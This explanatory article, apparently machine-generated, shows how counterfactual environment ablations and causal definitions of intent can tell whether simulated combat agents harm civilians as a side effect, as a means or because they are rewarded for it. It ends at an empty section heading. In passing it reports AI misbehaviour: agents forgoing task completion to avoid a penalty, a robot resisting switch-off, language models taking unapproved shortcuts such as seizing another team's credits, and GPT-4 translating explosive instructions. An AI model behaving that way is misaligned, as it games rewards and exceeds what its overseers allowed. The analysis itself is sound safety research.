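# Counterfactual environment ablations for diagnosing why simulated combat agents harm civilians

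## Two explanations for civilian harm in simulated combat

A counterfactual environment ablation is an experiment for finding out why a simulated agent behaves as it does. An agent is a program that observes a simulated world and chooses actions in it. The experimenter changes one feature of that world, lets the agent act again, and compares the new behaviour with the old. In simulated combat, this can help determine whether harm to civilians (simulated people who take no part in the fighting) is a by-product of winning or helps the agent win. It is usually not possible to tell from the record of a battle alone.

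In an invented battle, an agent commands a column of armoured vehicles and has to capture a bridge on the far side of a town. The column takes the direct road through a crowded market, shooting at defenders between the stalls, and captures the bridge with a few minutes to spare. Thirty civilians die. The simulator's log records every position, shot and death, and ends with a win.

Perhaps the agent took that road because it was the shortest. The deaths neither helped nor hindered it, and it would have driven the same way through an empty market. This is indifference, in which the agent gives no weight to harming civilians and does so as a side effect of something else it does.

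Or perhaps the defenders sent half the bridge's garrison to carry out the wounded whenever civilians were hit. Attacks through the market then succeeded more often than attacks by the ring road over thousands of practice battles, and training strengthened the habit. In that case the agent has an instrumental incentive, because the harm or its consequences help it reach its objective. We can't tell from the log which of these happened. It would show the garrison leaving in both cases, since an indifferent agent can also benefit from a diversion that didn't influence its choice of road.

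A third possible explanation is directly rewarded harm, in which the agent has learned to value the harm itself. This could happen if the training score added a point for every person killed, soldier or civilian. *Enhancing Building Safety Design for Active Shooter Incidents* (2024) provides a real example from architecture. To compare building layouts, it trains a simulated attacker with a reward for reaching occupants that depends on how many it has already reached. Harm is the attacker's whole task rather than a means to another goal.

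Both reasons can also apply at once. If the market road is the shortest route and the deaths there also empty the bridge, either fact might be enough to send the column that way. If so, the harm is overdetermined, and removing only one reason leaves the behaviour in place.

### Reward, policy and opponent

Many combat agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, describe the usual loop: the agent finds the world in some state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and finds itself in a new state. The policy is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into actions. Training adjusts the policy so that reward adds up to as much as possible over the long run. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the standard measure of "the long run",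 the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k+1}\;\middle|\;s_t=s\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that could happen under the policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Black and Darken set it to 0.93, so a reward ten decisions later counts about half as much.

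A civilian's death can enter this sum in two ways. It can be a term in $r$, or it can change which states come next and so change the rewards that follow. A positive term in $r$ gives directly rewarded harm. A death that leads to better-paid states gives an instrumental incentive. If a death does neither, the sum is the same with or without it, and an agent that maximizes the sum has no reason to care. (A later section replaces this rough sorting with a formal definition of a means.)

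Leaving civilians out of the reward therefore does not guarantee indifference. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues quote a 2016 warning by Dario Amodei and co-authors that a narrow objective "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". They illustrate it with one robot that breaks a vase in its path and another, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that goes out for coffee and kills everyone in the shop who stands between it and the purchase. Both objectives omit something people care about, but the coffee robot has an instrumental incentive, as defined here, because killing the customers in its way helps it get the coffee.

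An experimenter also can't learn everything about a trained policy from its reward formula. Training is approximate and often stops early; Black and Darken's agents were still improving when they reached their limit of 10 million steps. A policy can therefore keep habits that don't increase its reward, or fail to learn behavior that would.

The opponent also matters. Black and Darken train against a scripted opponent that attacks enemies in range and otherwise moves according to the positions of enemy units and cities. Harming civilians could not distract this opponent, because its rules don't include them. The garrison in the market battle has a stake in the civilians, meaning that its decisions depend on what happens to them. A designer can script that dependence, or an opponent can learn it. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025)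 explains that when several agents learn together, the environment keeps shifting for each one because the others' policies keep changing. An agent might therefore learn to attack markets while its opponent reacts to the deaths, and keep attacking them for a while after the opponent has stopped reacting.

### Changing the world to find the reason

Engineers use "ablation" to mean removing one part of a system to see what it contributed. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the ethical performance of autonomous machines, allows an ordinary ablation that replaces a drone's camera-based detection with perfect information from the simulator. If the drone still makes the same mistake, faulty detection was not the cause.

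An environment ablation does the same to the world around the agent. It removes or disables one feature of the simulation so that experimenters can compare the agent's behaviour with and without it. The ablation is "counterfactual" because experimenters want to know what this agent would have done in this battle if that one feature had been different. Nobody can rerun a real battle, but in a simulator experimenters can restore the same starting position, and often the same random draws, and change only that feature.

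Four main ablations can help diagnose why an agent harms civilians. The experimenter can remove the civilians, make harming them useless to the agent, make the opponent unaffected by what happens to them, or ensure that sparing them doesn't put the agent at a disadvantage.

### Why the reason matters

The right fix depends on why the agent harms civilians. Suppose that in the market battle a win earns 100 points and the direct road saves time worth 2 points. If the designer subtracts 0.1 points for each civilian death, thirty deaths on that road lose the agent 3 points. An indifferent agent should then learn to take the ring road, because the penalty outweighs the time saved. Opening a faster detour would also work, even without the penalty.

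Now suppose that the deaths also raise the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, because they draw off the garrison. The market road is then worth 22 points more than the ring road before the penalty, and the penalty of 3 only reduces that lead to 19. The designer would need to set the penalty above 0.73 points per death to make the ring road the better choice.

Some evidence suggests that when harming other parties serves no purpose, giving their interests a modest weight can reduce that harm considerably. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues multiply the expected future returns of others by a "caring coefficient" and add the result to the agent's own reward. At zero the agent is oblivious to everyone else, and higher values make it more considerate. In a simulation of cyber defence, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024) varied the weight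 on a second objective, network access for neutral users, from 0 to 1. Between about 0.3 and 0.6, those users gained a good deal of access while the attacker got hardly any further into the network. This favourable range could be narrower or absent in a battle.

When an agent has an instrumental incentive to harm civilians, a penalty discourages the harm but doesn't remove the advantage it brings. If harming civilians distracts the garrison, the agent still has reason to find harm that the penalty misses, such as wounding civilians instead of killing them or drawing the defenders' fire into the crowd. This is a prediction that nobody seems to have measured in combat. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe a related loophole in their method. It adds an extra reward term only when the agent finishes its task, so if that term is likely to lower the total reward, the agent may do better by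 never finishing. They prove that the loophole closes if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward, and at least one policy is sure to finish.

*Scalable Semantic Non-Markovian Simulation Proxy for Reinforcement Learning* (Mukherji, Parkar and colleagues, 2023) proposes building limits into the simulator itself, so that an agent can never carry out a forbidden action, whatever its reward. This should work well for harms that the designer foresaw. For unforeseen harms the incentive remains, and a more reliable fix is to change what the agent gains from harming civilians, for instance by giving the defenders separate medical teams so that wounded civilians no longer draw soldiers away from the garrison. A designer can make this change in a simulator, but an army usually cannot make it for its enemy. The same fix would not help with an indifferent agent, which would still drive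 through the market because it is on the agent's route.

If the scoring formula directly rewarded harm to civilians, developers need to correct it and then train the agent further, because correcting the formula does not by itself change a trained policy.

### Civilians in existing combat simulators

Most published training set-ups for combat agents leave out civilians. Black and Darken use Atlatl, a deliberately simple simulator from the Naval Postgraduate School. Two sides move units on a board of hexagons, which is ten by ten in their experiment. Each unit starts with 100 strength points, and a side scores one point for each point of damage it inflicts. When a unit falls below 50, it leaves the game and the other side scores its remaining strength. Some hexagons are cities. If there is only one city, the side holding it scores 24 points in each of the game's 40 phases, so capturing it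 early can earn close to 960 points, compared with 100 for destroying a unit.

Black and Darken's learning agent is a "manager" that tells a group of scripted units where to go. Its reward is

$$R=\max(R_m-P_g,\,0)\,\frac{S_{m,c}}{S_{m,o}}+B_tI_t$$

where $R_m$ is the group's accumulated score from kills, losses and cities, and $P_g$ is a 25-point penalty for choosing the same area as another manager. The fraction is the group's current strength divided by its original strength. The last term pays a bonus of 25 points when the game ends. Civilians appear nowhere in this formula, and nowhere in the 17 layers of map information that the manager receives. The cities have owners and no inhabitants.

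If a programmer added inhabitants and changed nothing else, the manager could not perceive them and would still earn its 24 points a phase for sending units into their streets. Unless the civilians got in the way of units, harming them would not affect the score, and indifference would be the obvious explanation for any deaths. But to save time, the programmer might enter the civilians as enemy units, which the software already handles. Killing one would then earn up to 100 points, so the harm would be directly rewarded. This risk would be greatest with a reward that emphasizes inflicting damage, like one of the Atlatl variants in *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024).

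Other set-ups use similar reward terms. In the TigerClaw scenario, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), the agent gains 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and for each unit that crosses a dry river bed, and loses 10 for each of its own units destroyed. For OneSAF, a US Army simulator, slides from SERC (2025), a systems engineering research centre, list a reward based on time, distance to the destination, the agent's health, the enemy's health and a penalty for leaving the area. The agent observes its distance to nearby buildings, but the slides list nothing about people inside them. In air combat, *DRG-MAPPO* (2026) rewards wins, kills and good firing positions, and penalises losses, exposure to missiles and straying out of bounds.

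Rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and at whom a force may fire, get more attention. *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023) uses ReLeGSim, a battalion-level game from Airbus and the German military in which one side attacks an area and the other must hold it to the end. The researchers warn that trained units may break such rules, partly because rewards are often too simple. Units rewarded only for eliminating enemies may put that ahead of everything else. In their system, an operator states an objective in ordinary language and the reward changes to match. They show one policy under two objectives, attacking as fast as possible and keeping its own losses low. Neither objective concerns civilians, but an operator could presumably add one that does in the same way.

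The gap dates back to at least 2006, when Wong's dissertation on civilians in military models found that the defence community had done little systematic research on civilian behaviour. More recent work quantifies civilian harm, but mostly in settings where no agent is trying to win a battle. In *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, Maathuis trains agents to judge whether a strike is proportionate, meaning that the expected collateral damage (incidental harm to civilians and their property) is not excessive for the military advantage. An agent sees one of 54 combinations of injury, death, property damage and advantage, and gets 10 points for agreeing with expert rules or loses 10 for disagreeing. The agent trained with one algorithm agreed every time, and the other agreed in fewer than half the cases. Neither agent fights, so harming civilians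 cannot help either of them win.

Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, look for automatic ways to weight ethical considerations when a simulator compares courses of action. They reason that casualties which stay high in every scenario do little to distinguish the options and should get less weight. If those casualties are civilians, this rule could push a simulated commander towards indifference to civilian harm in the wars where it is worst. Human players weigh risks to civilians in CNA's tabletop exercise, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in a Large Scale Contingency Operation Wargame* (2026). *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) scores language models on the targets they choose in simulated conflicts.

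As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the four ablations in a combat simulator with civilians. Using them there is a proposal, and the evidence for it comes from other settings. REBAR comes closest. Diller and colleagues sent a simulated drone to find and mark military targets in 215 generated configurations, which varied the direction of approach, the concealment of targets, and the density and proximity of civilians. The drone recognized objects well, distinguished civilians from enemies, and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near civilians when it should have held back, even in easy conditions.

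Since the agent classified civilians well, poor perception is an unlikely cause of the harm. Indifference is a reasonable guess, because the conditions that Diller and colleagues list for engaging a target cover confidence in the detection, views from several angles and consistent labels, but not who is nearby. However, they measured the failure without testing its cause. They varied how many civilians were present and how close they were, but not what the agent would gain by harming them, and all three of their density settings included civilians.

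## When harm is a means: a causal test and a worked example

An ablation can reveal why an agent harms civilians only if the rival explanations predict different behaviour in the changed environment. Deriving those predictions requires a stricter account of what makes harm a means, and is easier with a game small enough to work out by hand.

Take the market battle again, with simpler numbers. The agent can strike through the market, firing as it drives, or take the detour by the ring road, which harms nobody. If the detour is worth 0 points, the advantage of striking is a sum of four parts:

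$$A=s+m+c+g$$

The cost of sparing, $s$, is what the agent gives up by taking the detour, leaving aside any benefit from the harm itself. It is positive when the market road is quicker, and negative when that road is so narrow and exposed that the detour would be better even in an empty town. The material gain, $m$, is the physical benefit of the harm to the agent. For example, civilians fleeing the gunfire might set off mines that the defenders laid on the last stretch before the bridge, which both roads share, and so clear the way for the agent. The gain through the opponent's reaction, $c$, comes from soldiers leaving the bridge to carry out the wounded. Finally, $g$ is the value to the agent of harm that is rewarded directly.

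An agent that maximizes its score strikes whenever $A$ is above zero. Here are five that do:

| Agent | $s$ | $m$ | $c$ | $g$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Obstacle-clearing | −3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Coercive | −3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Overdetermined | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 11 |
| Directly rewarded | −1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The indifferent agent takes the market road because it is quicker. For the obstacle-clearing and coercive agents, the market road is in itself the worse route, but the harm compensates by clearing mines for the first and drawing the garrison away for the second. For the overdetermined agent, the market road is quicker and the harm also creates a diversion. The directly rewarded agent accepts a slightly worse road because it is rewarded for the deaths. Four of the five agents prefer to strike by the same margin, so knowing the margin would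 not let an experimenter tell those four apart.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem, with arrows from causes to effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes its three kinds of node. A decision node is a choice the agent makes, a utility node is something it tries to maximize, and a chance node is any other feature of the situation. Arrows into a decision node come from whatever the agent can observe when it chooses. In the paper's running example, a program recommends a daily calorie intake (the decision) to improve a user's fitness (the utility). The best intake depends on the user's physical activity, a chance node that the program cannot observe, so it relies on a step count.

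In the market battle the decision is the route and the utility is the score. Four paths connect them, one for each part of the advantage:

- route → journey → score, which carries $s$
- route → deaths → mines → score, which carries $m$
- route → deaths → garrison → score, which carries $c$
- route → deaths → score, which carries $g$

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has this incentive on a variable if it can gain or lose utility through its influence on that variable. The paper proves that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. (The one decision can be the choice of a whole policy.) In the market diagram, three such paths run through deaths. If the simulator's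 rules produced no arrow out of deaths, there would be no such path and no incentive, however many people the column killed.

Both halves of the path are necessary. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that an earlier definition gave a chess program an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, because the program would benefit, even when no move could cause the resignation. Similarly, the column might benefit from fog over the bridge, but it can't cause fog, so that benefit doesn't explain its choice of road.

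The formal definition compares two expected utilities. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}\right]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U\mid \mathrm{pa}\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}$ is what the agent observes when it decides, and $U$ is its utility. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility it would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while the agent's influence on everything else stayed the same. For the coercive agent, let $X$ be the deaths and $d$ the detour. The column still drives through the market, but nobody dies, so the garrison stays on the bridge and the agent's utility drops from 4 to −3. This drop means the agent has the incentive. For the indifferent agent, both sides equal 4, so it has no such incentive. Its strike kills just as many people, but the definition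 is meant to exclude side effects.

Without the deaths, the overdetermined agent's utility falls from 11 to 4, so it has an incentive to cause them. But 4 is still better than the detour's 0, so the agent would take the market road anyway, and the incentive does not decide its route.

A path in the graph is weaker evidence than this calculation. A graph "admits" an incentive if some set of numbers consistent with the graph would produce one, but the actual numbers may not. For example, the garrison may be able to react to casualties but have rules that give them no weight. Two effects might also cancel, as when the deaths clear mines worth 3 points but enrage the defenders, who then fight harder and lower the agent's score by 3. The graph also doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Finally, the criterion treats the direct path from deaths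 to score like the other two, so it does not distinguish an agent that uses harm from one that values it.

The criterion is better at ruling out the incentive than at confirming it. If the diagram is right and contains no path through the deaths, the incentive cannot exist. A simulator's programmers can often draw the diagram from their own code, but someone would have to measure a learned opponent's reactions, which the code does not specify.

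The training method also affects which paths exist. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains agents to optimize only one step at a time, with an added reward for steps that an overseer approves of. *MONA* (2025) uses the path criterion to prove that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only on the current state and the current step's rewards. If the garrison takes several steps to leave the bridge, the MONA agent would have no control incentive on the diversion unless the overseer's approval created one. No one seems to have tried MONA in simulated combat.

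### Intended outcomes

An incentive depends on the objective and the world, and an agent may have one without acting on it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines when an outcome is part of an agent's reason for acting. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action just as good for the agent.

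In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. If the insurer were going to pay Bob anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would still light the fire to get the money, so he did not intend to destroy the car, though he foresaw that he would.

Suppose an unrelated accident kills the same thirty civilians whichever road the column takes. For the coercive agent, the garrison then leaves the bridge, and the detour becomes worth 7 points, compared with 4 for the strike. The agent would now take the detour, so it intended the deaths. For the indifferent agent, the detour is still worth 0 and the strike 4. It would strike anyway, which means the deaths were a side effect.

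Guaranteeing the deaths under the detour adds $m+c+g$ to the detour's value, and removing the civilians subtracts the same amount from the strike's. Either way the strike's remaining advantage is $s$, so removing the civilians can replace the test in the definition. This substitution depends on the parts of the value adding independently. If an empty bridge were useful only to a column that arrived early, the detour would gain nothing from a guaranteed diversion, and the two tests could disagree.

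Intermediate steps toward a rewarded end also count as intended, even if the steps themselves aren't rewarded. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to fetch coffee and, along the way, gets beans, runs the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off. Each of these steps is intended in the sense that the robot could skip it if someone else guaranteed it.

The first approximation fails when an agent has several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, wants to look good to her friends, and wants the tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough to persuade her. If each is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 5, giving leaves her 7 better off. Guaranteeing her one benefit while she keeps her money gives her only 4, but guaranteeing two gives her 8, which is better than donating. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended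 if it belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that together make the alternative at least as good, where minimal means that no smaller part of the set would be enough. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to a minimal pair, so all three count as intended. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives but does not care about, does not count, because removing it from any set makes no difference.

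The same condition covers the overdetermined agent, whose strike is worth 11. The detour is worth 7 if the deaths are guaranteed and 4 if a quick journey is guaranteed. It reaches 11 only when both are guaranteed, so the minimal set contains both the quick journey and the deaths. The agent therefore intended both, even though it would have driven through an empty market.

In symbols, leaving out one refinement, an agent following policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes in a set $Y$ if $Y$ is a minimal set for which some alternative policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

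$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\le\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{Y_\pi}\right]$$

where $U_{Y_\pi}$ is the utility when the outcomes in $Y$ are fixed at the values they would have had under $\pi$. The refinement concerns chance. Ward and colleagues imagine a spy who sends submarines signals to lure them into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine blunders into the mines at random, the spy did not intentionally cause that. The definition therefore applies to particular settings of the random factors as well as particular outcomes. In some battles the garrison will have left the bridge for other reasons before the column arrives. Deaths in those battles were not a means to anything, even if the same policy uses deaths as a means elsewhere, so experimenters should match the random draws between runs.

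This test depends on the agent's beliefs about the world, which are hard to inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the experimenter fixes an outcome in the actual environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller change would have had the same effect, the agent behaviourally intended the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that chooses optimally after every intervention and departs from its alternative policy only for a strict gain. These conditions are demanding, and the test works only on agents that can adapt. Real agents may not meet the strict-gain condition and may break ties either way. Setting $s$ to exactly 0 in the worked game would leave the indifferent agent with a tie, so the experimenter does better to make the detour slightly superior.

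Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to agents in CoinRun, a video game in which a coin normally lies at the far right end of each level. When they put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on those levels, the agent kept running to the end, so getting the coin was not alone a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course. The researchers concede that they could not feasibly check every minimal set.

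They also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. It urged a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help, but recommended aspirin instead when the user added that an ambulance was on its way. This suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user to seek help. (*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) later built benchmarks on the same procedure.) In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But naming C-4 probably made the model recognize the text or give more weight to avoiding harm. The intervention changed more than the outcome it was supposed to hold fixed, and a careless change to a simulated battlefield could do the same.

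### Terror bombers and tactical bombers

Philosophers had worked on a similar problem for decades. The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard pair of wartime examples. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. The number of deaths and their likelihood are the same in both cases.

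In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett doubted that the difference between the terror bomber and the tactical bomber has any moral weight, but tried to define it. Bennett's test is whether each bomber would have been less likely to carry out the raid if they had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on what else changes along with that belief. If nothing else changes, the terror bomber still expects morale to collapse, and both bombers go ahead. If the bombers draw every conclusion they can, the tactical bomber reasons that a raid without deaths must have missed the factory, and both call it off. The test separates them only if their beliefs about the effects of the deaths change and their beliefs about the causes stay the same. The terror bomber then cancels because morale would no longer collapse, while the tactical bomber still expects to hit the factory and goes ahead.

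A well-designed ablation follows this last reading. The experimenter deletes the civilians, lets the consequences follow, and leaves the road, the mines and the garrison's orders unchanged. Deleting the whole market along with its people would also change the route, which is the same problem as the tactical bomber's missed factory.

Bennett then raised a difficulty for the whole idea of a means. The terror bomber only needs the bodies to lie still until the enemy believes them dead and the war ends, so strictly no one has to die. By the same reasoning, an arsonist who wants insurance money only needs the building to stay in ashes until the insurer pays. The test question therefore implies that the terror bomber intends the appearance of death and merely foresees the deaths. Bennett found this absurd and took it to suggest that the concept had no firm foundation.

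A simulator can run Bennett's thought experiment with an ordinary code change. Civilians fall when hit, look dead to both sides, set off mines as before, and get up unharmed after the battle. The strike keeps $s$, $m$ and $c$ and loses only $g$. Four of the five agents still strike, by the same margins as before, and the directly rewarded agent stops, with a margin of −1. Apparent death therefore isolates the value an agent puts on real deaths. An agent that had learned to value the sight of people falling would still strike. In the reverse test, civilians really die, but where the defenders cannot see them. The coercive agent should then stop, because the garrison stays where it is.

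Although the mere appearance of harm would satisfy the coercive agent, the agent still exploits the civilians by the standard the philosopher Warren Quinn proposed. Quinn was replying to the objection that such an agent does not use harm as a means. His test, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is whether the agent furthers its purpose by deliberately involving the victims, even if the harm itself is not useful. This seems the better test for someone trying to fix the agent, because in the ordinary simulator the agent can produce the appearance of harm only by shooting people.

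Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, state the distinction in a form that a theorem prover can check. Under their rule, an effect is a side effect if the goal would still come about with the entities involved in that effect removed, and otherwise it is a means. Removing the civilians from the game applies the same test. They call the definition far from perfect, and one of its faults appears when the victims are obstacles. In Stuart Russell's coffee shop example, a robot kills the customers to clear its path. It would still get its coffee if they were absent, so the rule classes their deaths as a side effect. The worked game avoids this problem because the obstacle is the mines, which stay in place when the civilians are removed. If the crowd itself blocked the road, removing it would let the column through, and the rule would class the deaths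 as a side effect even if the column had killed the civilians to clear the way.

Another objection is that a diagnosis may not hold in other environments. In *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, Di Nucci argues that the bomber cases leave out a crucial fact. If the tactical bomber (Di Nucci says "strategic") does not believe that killing children would weaken the enemy, we cannot rule out that the same bomber would have become a terror bomber given that belief. The point applies fully to agents that maximize a score. Only $g$ belongs to the agent alone, while $m$ and $c$ depend on mines and soldiers. If the indifferent agent is placed in a town where deaths empty the bridge, it will learn to use them. A finding of indifference therefore applies only to the environment tested, and an experimenter who wants to know about other environments has to add a gain from harm and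 test the agent again.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses the legal theorist Duff's account of intent to defend applying these ideas even to a policy that does no planning and has no model of the world. In that account, a person intends an outcome when they want it, believe an act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Reward can stand in for the want, and training for the belief, because training makes an act more frequent when it tends to produce the outcome. The paper concedes that this may stretch "belief" too far and turns to Duff's alternative test, under which a person intends those effects whose absence would make the action a failure in their eyes.

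Duff's test and Ward and colleagues' minimal-set definition lead to different conclusions about the overdetermined agent. A strike without deaths would still earn it 4 points more than the detour, which is hardly a failure, so it did not intend the deaths by Duff's test, but it did by the minimal-set definition. The minimal-set definition is safer for a designer to use. A designer who relied on Duff's test would treat the road as the whole problem, build a better detour, and find the column still going through the market.

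### Five agents under four changes

Each of the four ablations changes one or more terms in the sum. Removing the civilians sets $m$, $c$ and $g$ to 0. Making harm useless sets $m$ and $c$ to 0 but keeps any learned value of the deaths. Removing the opponent's stake sets $c$ to 0. Making the detour slightly better sets $s$ to −1. "Yes" means the agent still strikes along the market road, whether or not anyone is there, and the number in brackets is the remaining advantage of doing so.

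| Agent | Civilians removed | Harm made useless | No opponent's stake | Detour slightly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Yes (4) | Yes (4) | Yes (4) | No (−1) |
| Obstacle-clearing | No (−3) | No (−3) | Yes (4) | Yes (6) |
| Coercive | No (−3) | No (−3) | No (−3) | Yes (6) |
| Overdetermined | Yes (4) | Yes (4) | Yes (4) | Yes (6) |
| Directly rewarded | No (−1) | Yes (4) | Yes (4) | Yes (4) |

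The last column fixes the difference between the detour and the market road at 1 point. This narrows the difference for the obstacle-clearing and coercive agents, whose detour was already 3 points better. They would strike in either case, because the harm brings them 7 points.

Two yes-or-no tests can sort agents into at most four groups, so telling five agents apart takes at least three tests. This game needs all four, because each test separates two agents that the other three cannot. Removing the civilians separates the overdetermined agent from the directly rewarded one, making harm useless separates the obstacle-clearing agent from the directly rewarded one, changing the opponent's stake separates the obstacle-clearing agent from the coercive one, and offering a better detour separates the indifferent agent from the overdetermined one. The apparent-death test could replace removing the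 civilians, since it separates the same two agents.

Taking the same road after the civilians are removed does not prove that an agent is indifferent to them, and assuming that it does is the most tempting mistake. Two of the five agents take the same road, and the deaths are worth 7 points to one of them, the overdetermined agent. An agent that harms a crowd to clear a blocked road would be a third case. It would drive through if the crowd were removed, but it would take the detour if harming the crowd could not clear the road. Its test results would be yes, no, yes, yes, which matches none of the five agents.

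The diagnosis depends on which changed worlds the agent strikes in, as well as how many. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a related method for judging whether an agent's behaviour aims at a given result. The method computes an "intention quotient" for a recorded run, and if the score falls between a lower and an upper threshold, it generates further counterfactual scenarios and averages over them. Averaging suits that question, but here it would hide the difference between the indifferent agent and the directly rewarded agent, which both strike in three of the four changed worlds, for opposite reasons.

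The closest measured evidence to this design comes from office work. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven tasks at a computer terminal, such as keeping a cloud service running on a short budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. They then varied the situation and ran each model three times on every version of each task, for a total of 210 runs per version.

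When the shortcut was permitted, making it useless for the task reduced its use from about 17 runs in 210 to 1, a drop of 7.6 percentage points. This corresponds to setting the gain from harm to zero. In another comparison, with the shortcut forbidden, blocking the official route increased use of the shortcut from 4 runs to 37, or 15.7 points. This corresponds to making it harder to spare civilians. Telling the models that success was critical changed nothing. The shortcut's usefulness and the difficulty of the alternative therefore both affected behaviour, and the experiment could detect each effect separately.

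The agents' behaviour was much less clear-cut than that of the agents in the table. Even with the official route blocked, in most runs the agent did not take the shortcut, and it often left the task unfinished. Two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases across the benchmark. A real experiment would have to compare rates of striking over many battles, and a partial drop in the rate might mean that an agent had several reasons to strike or that it responded only some of the time. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues stress that they recorded behaviour, not motives.

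### Combining the changes

Their design changed one factor per comparison, so no version combined a blocked route with a useless shortcut. This sensibly limits the number of versions, but it misses overdetermined harm. The overdetermined agent strikes in all four changed worlds. It still gains 4 points from the quicker road when the opponent's stake is removed, and 6 from the diversion when the detour is improved. Its advantage falls to −1, and it stops, only when $s=-1$ and $c=0$ together. These are the two members of the minimal set under Ward and colleagues' definition.

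Four yeses can have other causes. An agent might have a quicker road and also benefit from the mines going off, or have a quicker road and also value the deaths. Or it might not respond to anything. Pairing the better detour with each of the other changes tells these apart:

| Agent with four yeses | Better detour, no opponent's stake | Better detour, harm useless | Better detour, no civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
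| Quick road and diversion (4, 0, 7, 0) | No (−1) | No (−1) | No (−1) |
| Quick road and cleared mines (4, 7, 0, 0) | Yes (6) | No (−1) | No (−1) |
| Quick road and valued deaths (4, 0, 0, 5) | Yes (4) | Yes (4) | No (−1) |
| Unresponsive | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Once the detour is better, convenience no longer hides the other reason, and the remaining changes work as they did on the simpler agents. An experimenter with little computing time could therefore start with the better detour and keep it while trying the other changes. But they would not learn whether convenience alone would have been enough, because that takes at least one run with the original road and no civilians.

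Gains from harm can also overlap. Consider an agent with the values (−3, 4, 4, 0), for which the mines and the diversion each bring 4 points. Removing the opponent's stake leaves it 1 point ahead, so it still strikes, and its results on the four tests match the obstacle-clearing agent's exactly. A designer might then deal with the mines and leave the garrison alone, and the column would keep attacking the market for the diversion. An agent with the values (−5, 3, 3, 0) needs both gains to come out ahead, so it stops when either is removed and looks purely coercive. A fifth test that disables only the mines, so that $m=0$ while $c$ stays, distinguishes both agents from the ones they resemble. The obstacle-clearing agent stops, but the agent with two sufficient gains continues. The agent that needs both gains stops, but a purely coercive agent continues.

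Switching each of the four parts on or off in every combination gives sixteen worlds, few enough to run in a fast simulator. The last row of the table is a harder case, in which the agent keeps striking through an empty market even though a better road is available and it has nothing to gain. This agent is not maximizing its score in the changed world, and no assignment of $s$, $m$, $c$ and $g$ describes it. It may be repeating what it learned while training in the original world.

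## Testing a frozen policy and retraining an agent

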